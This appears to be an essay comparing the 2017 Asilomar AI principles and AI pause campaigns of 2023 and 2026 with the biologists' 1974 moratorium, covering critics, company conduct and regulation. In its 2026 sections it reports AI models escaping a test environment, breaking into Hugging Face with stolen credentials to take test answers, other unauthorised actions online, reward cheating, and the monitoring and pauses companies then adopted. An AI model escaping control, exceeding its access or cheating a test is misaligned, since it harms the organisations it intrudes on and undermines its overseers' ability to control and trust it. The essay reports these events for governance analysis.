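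Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that undirected intelligence could still be beneficial and that a carefully controlled system could still do harm. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, doubted that AI had a profession that could build a shared culture. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that architects and doctors need training and licences, but anyone who can write code is a programmer. This lack of agreed membership makes it hard to impose a code of ethics on programmers.

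Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, form the largest group. They call for AI systems that are safe, compatible with human values and respectful of privacy and liberty. If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why, and a competent human should be able to audit any part an AI system plays in a court's decision. Under the principles, designers share moral responsibility for how people use their systems. Everyone should benefit from AI, humans should choose which decisions to hand over, and those who control powerful systems should not undermine civic life. Principle 18 calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

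Many of these principles can be read in very different ways. Blue and Hogan point out that principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. Lin worried that principle 14, on benefiting "as many people as possible", rests on the idea that adding up benefits settles moral questions, which could justify hurting a small group to help a large one.

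Principles 19 to 23 deal with the longer term. They advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and call for care and planning in proportion to the stakes. They also call for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and for superintelligence to serve all humanity.

Tegmark admits that some of the 23 principles sound about as controversial as praising motherhood, but he argues that many have "real teeth" and tests this by negating them. Saying that superintelligence is impossible contradicts principle 19, and calling research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) a waste contradicts principle 21. People do hold these opposing views, so the principles have some content. But both examples are opinions, and a laboratory could hold the right opinions without changing what it does. For companies, it is more useful to ask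 which actions would break a principle.

### What the signatories' companies did

Principle 5, on avoiding races, says that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A company would break it by skipping an agreed safety test to beat a rival to market, but in 2017 the companies had not agreed on any tests. They have cooperated a little since then. In 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded an industry body to share safety practices, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and meet other conditions, but the clause still makes its safety standards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

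The meeting also did not limit the number of competitors. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Amodei all had ties to OpenAI in January 2017. By the summer of 2024, Altman was running OpenAI and the other three had each founded a rival.

A breach of principle 4, which calls for transparency among developers, is easier to identify. Quartz reports that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not explain how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. Sutskever, who had signed the principles, said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. He may have had a good argument, because publishing how to build a dangerous system could make the world less safe. In that case principles 4 and 6 conflict, and the signatories never agreed on which should come first.

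Principle 18 states that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", but does not specify who should avoid it. Governments run arms races, and none signed the principles, although companies can still supply those governments. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute followed up with a pledge that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Google promised that year not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. This did not in itself break principle 18, since a company can work for an army without building weapons that choose their own targets. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons fits the principle better, although there is no sign that the principle caused it.

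Principle 19, on capability caution, advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on future AI capabilities, because experts disagree about those limits. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle and signed, but said it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared the principle to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case, and thought that nobody would be worse off if the worst case never came. This ignores the possibility that preparing for it would distract from other problems, which was Weld's concern.

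A company would break principle 19 by planning as if AI will never be able to do some dangerous thing, but not by telling investors that superintelligence is certain to arrive in a few years, even though that is also a strong assumption without consensus behind it. The principle restrains only sceptics, so an ambitious laboratory can follow it without giving anything up. It was still good advice, since AI has improved much faster than most sceptics expected in 2017.

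Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or numbers. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that rewrites computer programs and tests the results. Engineers used it to speed up part of the software that trains Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. DeepMind could fairly say that it designed AlphaEvolve to find algorithms rather than to improve itself, and that 1% is not rapid. OpenAI would find it harder to make the same reply, because it said in October 2025 that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The leading companies have safety policies that cover AI systems able to speed up AI research, so they can say that they comply. But an outsider could hardly prove a breach, because each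 company wrote its own thresholds and the 2017 signatories never defined "strict".

Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission contradicted this most plainly in 2024, when it proposed a national programme to race to AGI and acquire it, but the commissioners had never agreed to the principle. The companies say they work for everyone's benefit, and a shareholder's profit does not disprove this. Lin thought this principle was perhaps the most ambitious, because people would first have to agree on common values or else choose whose values to follow.

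### Principles without a funder

| | Statement of 1975 | Principles of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | recombinant DNA experiments | all AI research and use |
| How participants agreed | show of hands on each section | survey, with 90% support required |
| Practical instructions | precautions for four levels of risk | none |
| Work to postpone | three types of experiment | none |
| Enforcement | NIH grant conditions from 1976 | none |

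Nobody had the power over AI developers that the NIH had over university biologists through its grants. The Future of Life Institute had used money from Musk and the charity Open Philanthropy to fund 37 of the about 300 teams that applied for grants, and it could have made the principles a condition of that funding. But the teams were studying how to make AI safe, so they were the least likely to break the principles. Google had paid about $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, and a research grant would not have changed what it did there.

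The missing funder is only part of the explanation, because biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Those guidelines specified the equipment a given experiment needed. An AI company that wanted to follow the Asilomar principles in 2017 would have found little guidance in them on what its engineers should do differently. Quartz suggests that AI needs an industry-wide agreement, like the one the biologists had, on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them. Such an agreement would have been hard to reach through a 90% vote among competing companies.

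### Hibbard's refusal to sign

Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and had been a guest in Puerto Rico but not at Asilomar, raised one of the earliest objections on 1 February 2017 in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). Principles 7 and 8 require explanations only when AI causes harm or is involved in court decisions. Hibbard expected advanced AI to influence people in ways too subtle for them to notice, so he wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced system was for and how it worked.

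His concern was partly political. Companies that offer free services earn money by carrying other people's persuasive messages, and he thought an intelligent machine that was also a constant companion could shape its users' opinions far more effectively. He also saw that the principles were ambiguous. People's values conflict, and without transparency the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret words like "human values" and "healthy" fairly.

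Hibbard expected developers to object that openness would help criminals and give competitors an advantage. He replied to the first objection that algorithms mattered less than data, and that governments could find hidden AI projects by their use of processors, bandwidth and electricity. To the second, he said only that the stakes were too high for it to matter. Six years later, OpenAI gave nearly the same two reasons for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. Hibbard's case is much stronger for disclosing what a system is for than for disclosing how it works. A company can disclose that it designed a chatbot to sell advertising without helping anyone build a weapon, but a full account of how a powerful model works might help someone build one.

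Hibbard thought that he or two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a strong transparency principle if the institute had invited any of them. Even then, sixteen company employees could have voted it down.

### Blue and Hogan's three charges

Blue and Hogan, who teach at Canadian universities, place the principles in the tradition of the 1975 Asilomar conference and accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, shutting the public out and strengthening the industry's control over AI. Their paper has some factual errors. It puts attendance at over 1,000, about seven times the number on the organisers' list, perhaps because they confused attendees with the researchers who signed the principles. It also says the conference was concerned with ways to "circumvent regulation", but the published schedule includes a session on how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI.

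Blue and Hogan argue that the institute used the principles to spread longtermism, the view that protecting the far future, including from human extinction, is a leading moral priority. They argue that it also used them to draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination. There is good evidence that the organisers wanted to make concern about distant dangers respectable. Anthony Aguirre, another founder, told AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, that the institute grew out of thinking about the long-term future. Tegmark was delighted that leading researchers had endorsed principles on superintelligence, something he had thought impossible two years earlier. According to Slate Star Codex, the organisers scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence between days on weapons, bias and jobs so that guests could tell colleagues they had come for the other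 topics.

But 18 of the 23 principles are not about the long term, and a person can accept the other five without being a longtermist. Lin's criticism of principle 21 helps to show where longtermism would matter. Planners are supposed to match their efforts to a risk's "expected impact", and one way to calculate that is to multiply the harm by its probability. Lin warned that a large enough catastrophe would dominate the sum even at a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, the result would be 80 expected deaths, too few to dominate the sum. If it also prevented ten thousand trillion future lives, the result would be 100 million, but only for someone who counts those lives. Many people who fear AI now expect the danger within a decade or so, and they can make their case by counting only people already alive.

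Blue and Hogan are mostly right about public participation. The Future of Life Institute calls its conferences "invite-only", and only guests could change the principles, though anyone could sign the finished version. The organisers posted videos of many talks but discouraged guests from reporting who had said what. By contrast, 21 journalists attended the 1975 conference. Alexander noticed that the guests were mostly American and European and had few contacts among Chinese or Russian researchers, a drawback for people who hoped to prevent an arms race.

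The paper's list of missing critics is less reliable. Blue and Hogan name Meredith Whittaker among those absent from the conference, but she is in the front row of the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic of the industry, spoke on the panel about AI and law. Blue and Hogan also mention the Distributed AI Research Institute, which did not exist until 2021, and its founder Timnit Gebru, who was still a doctoral student in January 2017. Neither Whittaker nor Crawford was fully independent, because Whittaker then worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft. No one at the conference had been chosen to speak for people whom AI systems had already harmed, for example through a wrong decision about a loan or parole.

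The charge of industry control is based on a real difference from the 1975 conference. Berg thought that scientists at public institutions had to find common cause with the public before corporate scientists dominated a field, and by 2017 companies already led much of AI research. Three of the seven members of the 2017 conference's scientific committee worked for Microsoft, Google or IBM. Musk and Tallinn, who helped pay for the conference, had both invested in DeepMind. But Blue and Hogan exaggerate the difference, because Stanford had applied for its patent on recombinant DNA before the 1975 conference met.

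It is harder to show that the principles gave the companies more control. Blue and Hogan cite Google's firing of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, as evidence that such principles fail to change companies. But principles that companies ignore can help those companies only if they lead others to think laws are unnecessary. Blue and Hogan do not identify a law that failed for this reason, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 anyway. Principle 9 slightly supports their claim, because it describes designers as having an "opportunity" to shape the moral consequences of AI and gives the public no matching role.

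### What defenders can say

Defenders of the principles can point out that they came early. In January 2017 few AI researchers had said anything publicly about superintelligence, and one speaker at the conference described a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI safety in secret, then found that his professor was doing the same. Blue and Hogan accept that the principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks. The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force.

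The drafting also involved people from outside industry. Academics formed a majority of the scientific committee, and campaigners against autonomous weapons took part. Lin signed because he thought the institute had combined the best of many earlier lists rather than inventing another. He said that norms were much better than nothing, but that people who relied on them as their main defence would be "in for a rough ride".

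The best argument for the principles may be that they gave critics something to quote. The institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause cited principle 20, which says advanced AI should be planned for with proper care, and complained that this was not happening. The complaint was more embarrassing because industry leaders had endorsed the principle. But embarrassment is a weak penalty for a company with billions of dollars at stake, and OpenAI kept training models.

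The institute's website still describes the principles as among the earliest and most influential of their kind, but the institute now campaigns for binding rules on companies. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Tegmark said that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act. In September the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its position on superintelligence has changed even more. Principle 23 would let a company build superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on building it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it.

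## Calls to pause AI, from the 2023 letter to the 2026 slowdown

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. In the summer of 2026, after AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training for a few weeks, and that September their chief executives said the whole industry should slow down. Journalists have compared this slowdown with the biologists' moratorium of 1974, which everyone observed for the seven months it lasted.

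### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) cited the companies' own commitments to argue for a six-month pause. It quoted the 2017 Asilomar principles, which several company leaders had signed, and a recent OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models. "That point is now," the letter said. It called for a public, verifiable pause covering every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules with outside experts, and independent auditors would check compliance. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

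The organisers also wrote that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and a footnote gave four examples: human cloning, changes to the DNA that people pass on to their children, experiments that make germs more dangerous, and eugenics. These are uneven precedents. The US government stopped funding some of the germ experiments in 2014 but allowed funding again in 2017. A Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had made gene-edited babies, although most scientists in his field thought nobody should do so yet. Eugenics was more a policy than a technology, and several countries sterilised people under eugenic policies for decades.

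The biologists' moratorium was not on the list, but nine days later the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave the 1975 conference as its example of an earlier pause. The institute argued that stepping back can build trust between scientists and the public, and so speed up progress later. Its account of the moratorium was loose. It dated the halt to "the 60's and 70's", though nobody made recombinant DNA until 1972, and it left out the National Institutes of Health, whose grants gave the later rules much of their force.

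The best-known criticism came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter's first footnote cited their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. But the paper was about the risks of ever-larger language models, including biased training data, energy use and people's habit of seeing a mind behind fluent text, a mistake the letter itself made. In a statement that Gebru's institute published on 31 March, the four said that the harms of AI come from what companies do now, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce, and thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from this. They agreed with some of the letter's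 proposals, including labels for AI-generated media.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Dangerous autonomous AI is harder to dismiss as imaginary after models have broken into a real company's systems. But the models broke into another company's systems during a test that OpenAI was running, and the four critics wanted developers to answer for this kind of conduct.

The letter failed as a request to the laboratories. Elon Musk signed it about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. The institute's list of prominent signatories included three DeepMind researchers but nobody who ran OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. By contrast, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who signed the 1974 letter, had developed the method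 it restricted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei writes that he still thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense". The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he says that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for research on the models themselves, but a weaker one to the letter's other aim of agreeing on audits and safety rules. Companies could have done that in 2023 without a more capable model to study, and they would then have had rules in place by 2026.

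The institute's next large campaign, in 2025, was for a moratorium on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

### What the employees asked for in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to their cybersecurity test. Hugging Face contained the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

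On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

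The signatories neither asked any company to slow down nor named a level of danger at which companies should. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it. This caution made the letter easy to sign. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count on the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison, a programmer and blogger, wrote about it.

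The letter was also less of a revolt than employees' letters usually are. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Chicago scientists, by contrast, sent their 1945 petition to officials who did not want to read it.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thought the wording was much too soft. The signatories began by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree over whether the chance of disaster is below 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatures. Both are probably right. The people who build AI had not asked for a halt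 in either 2023 or July 2026, and the second letter attracted them with a weaker request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI paused first, stopping some AI training for two weeks in August because of the Hugging Face break-in (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quotes her as saying that pacing does not mean a fixed delay, and that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The article also lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI. Their departures raise the question of who there would judge how much time was enough.

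Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), and Nolan reported it two days later. In July the company had revealed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

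The pause covered only part of Anthropic's work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both companies had traced some of the trouble to this kind of training, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. Most of the suspended training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause, but some high-risk exercises had not.

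The companies used the time to change their safeguards. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. These changes are narrow, but they are more than the 2023 letter achieved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field now needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.

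The US government had already intervened that summer. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these decisions as made with few rules and little transparency. They affected who could use finished models, while the companies' own pauses affected training. But they cast doubt on the idea that Washington could do nothing without new tools. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues that the government could require American companies to slow down today, with "little setup time", and that preparation would mainly make this cheaper and more effective.

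### What the leaders promised in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei went further than the July letter and wrote that companies must slow down now. He argued that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

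Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He ruled out a halt. He said pacing meant taking adequate time to make models safe, and that progress would "still seem fast".

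Musk responded favourably. Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that companies did not have to wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules. OpenAI also said it would put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. President Trump objected to a slowdown.

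On 29 September, two weeks after the heads of three rival companies had agreed that AI should slow down, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

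By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so Amodei had started to keep the one promise that depended on him alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he credited the accord with recommending similar steps to the rest of the industry, and praised the White House for agreeing to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The limits on speed did not yet exist. He proposed them again, as two of five principles for a future law:

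- assessments of risk
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a wider power to pace the most advanced development

He said that Anthropic had taken voluntary steps towards all this, and wrote that "now everything is happening faster". The September statements had led to more supervision at one company and much discussion, but there was no sign yet of the slower progress Amodei had called for.

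### Who made the comparison with 1974

On 22 October, National Public Radio broadcast Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety. Could AI leaders follow their guide?* (2026), which presented the AI slowdown as a collective action problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". The biologists of 1974 were in fact joining pieces of DNA, decades before gene editing. The next day, the public radio programme Here & Now ran *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), a title that presupposes the earlier pause holds lessons for AI.

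Historians commented on the comparison before any of this happened. Rice Magazine observes that people ask "Is this another Asilomar moment?" whenever a powerful technology arrives, AI included. In February 2025 Luis Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that technologies change but the ways people reason about what might happen "are very familiar". He was talking about new biological research. His remark explains why people keep making the comparison, but it doesn't endorse it. Matthew Cobb took the blunter view that it was already too late for AI.

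Roy Curtiss, a biologist who took part in the 1975 Asilomar conference, recalled that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society" (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic did the same in the summer of 2026, when each decided what to pause and when to start again.

### The three episodes side by side

| | Moratorium of 1974 | Letter of 2023 | Company pauses of 2026 |
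|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | biologists, mostly at universities and public institutes | a few companies | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who paid | mainly governments | investors and parent companies | investors and customers |
| What stopped | two types of experiment | nothing | some training, and some security tests at Anthropic |
| For how long | seven months | at least six months requested | two weeks at OpenAI, several weeks for most of the work at Anthropic |
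| What would end the halt | an evaluation of the hazards, or a way to contain them | shared safety rules under outside audit | each company's own judgement |
| How others would see a breach | published results, gossip, requests for materials | a "verifiable" pause, with computing power as a possible measure | company statements |
| What delay cost | time, and perhaps credit for a discovery | ground lost to rivals | ground lost to rivals, and possibly a lower share price |

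The row on breaches shows a difference that neither broadcaster's headline suggests, which is that AI companies have more to gain from breaking the rules in secret. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment in 1974 had little to gain until the results were published, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company can profit from a secret model by using it, for example, to write code or design the next model. The biologists could therefore manage without inspectors, but AI companies probably can't, so Amodei's embedded evaluators are more important than they may sound. They could see training that the public would never hear about, if every serious competitor let them in.

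Delay is also riskier for AI companies than it was for the biologists. Seven months without certain experiments was annoying for an ambitious biologist, but the grant continued and so did most of the laboratory's work. An AI company can lose customers within weeks to a rival with a better model. Universities could also agree to postpone research, while competing companies that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

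The biologists stopped before anything had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their models had entered other people's systems. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" and signed the July letter hoped that next time they would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

Whether these differences rule out a voluntary halt depends on what the companies want. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Companies could not rely on each other's promises to stop, because each would gain by breaking its own. Fountain's phrase, that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does, describes an easier problem, known in game theory as an assurance game. Each company would prefer to slow down if it could be sure that the others were doing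 so, so good evidence about its rivals would be enough without the threat of punishment.

The biologists were close to the second situation. Paul Berg had given up his own experiment before he asked others to wait, and he was alarmed that another laboratory might do it anyway. Altman and Amodei say they are in the second situation too. If they mean it, inspections could be enough to start a slowdown among American companies. The slowdown would also need penalties if a company only says so, or if a Chinese rival would race regardless.

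One company could test the others' intentions by stopping first. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving defended a version of this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), after the blogger Scott Alexander argued against unilateral pauses. Irving imagines a leading laboratory that stops training more capable models on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The loss would be limited, and rivals would have to show whether they had meant what they said. Irving admits that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence, as a conditional promise would require. Nobody has tried this on such a scale. The pauses of August came closest, but each company was fixing its own problem, and neither made resuming training conditional on what the other did.

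Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down within one country would not provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), published on 1 December, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The Asilomar biologists never had to settle a disagreement like this, because they needed only enough time to hold a conference and draw up precautions for experiments they could already describe.

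### Berg's warning

Berg ended his 2008 essay in *Nature* with advice for other fields. He thought scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree as early as possible with the wider public on how to regulate a new technology. Once company scientists dominate the research, he wrote, "it will simply be too late".

By this standard, AI had missed its chance before the 2023 letter, because companies were already building nearly all of the notable models. The letter's academic signatories had very little to give up themselves, because they could not afford to train a model like GPT-4. They were outsiders asking companies to pause, whereas Berg had already paused his own experiments when he asked his colleagues to do the same.

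The later history of biotechnology partly supports Berg's warning. Companies came to dominate the field and still followed the federal guidelines, but the guidelines were in place before the companies became dominant. A new company could adopt a list of precautions that its scientists already knew from university laboratories. AI companies grew large without such a list, so they now have to agree on one while competing for customers.

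However, Berg was writing about scientists who help make the rules, so his warning does not show that it is too late for governments to act. Cambridge passed binding rules for laboratories in 1977, and companies moved there anyway. States regulate banks, airlines and drug makers, which were profitable long before their strictest rules arrived. Large companies can still slow regulation and fight over its details. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Some companies could benefit from that slowness.

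### Regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies' calls for a slowdown are a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race in September, was about to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and he does not want Amodei to decide the pace even if his fears are genuine. EconoTimes asks in the subtitle of *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether the slowdown is "a safety pause or a strategic retreat".

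In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) responds to the accusation of hidden motives by writing that he signed the July letter because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people make the accusation partly because believing the signatories would be frightening. He may well be right about the people he knows, but Karpf's objection does not depend on insincerity, since a company leader can honestly fear AI and still favour the rules that suit the company.

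A better reply is that Amodei wants Congress to pass a law, while many of the biologists at Asilomar accepted their own rules to avoid harsher ones from Congress. He also proposes that outsiders work inside his company, and he supports speed limits that would apply to it. His company therefore does not fit the pattern that some people cite Asilomar to show, in which scientists regulate themselves to keep the government out.

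The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Berg's committee had also asked for federal guidelines, though from an agency that biologists trusted. A request for binding rules also doesn't disprove capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A market leader that asked for strict rules would fit his theory.

So the details of the rules matter more than the fact that companies ask for them. Audits and risk assessments take a larger share of a small company's income than of Anthropic's, but this need not be a serious problem if the law covers only the largest developers. Developers who release their models openly have more reason to worry. Willison noted that Anthropic was absent from a letter defending open models, though the company says it has never wanted to ban them. A speed limit is harder to classify.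 It would constrain the leading companies most, since they are nearest the limit, but it could also keep the companies in their current order, with Anthropic ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure companies that might hesitate to join, but a critic could quote the same words as evidence for the charge.

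The accord the companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, which looks more like the arrangement the biologists preferred. But Trump chose those terms, so they are poor evidence of what Amodei wanted. His aims will be easier to judge once Congress has a bill that imposes costs and the companies' lobbyists have to support or oppose particular clauses.

Lifland's proposal would be a harder test. If Anthropic supported an immediate halt to its own research, with evaluators able to confirm the halt, few people could accuse it of protecting its profits. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Those reasons may be sound, but Anthropic would still decide when to stop.
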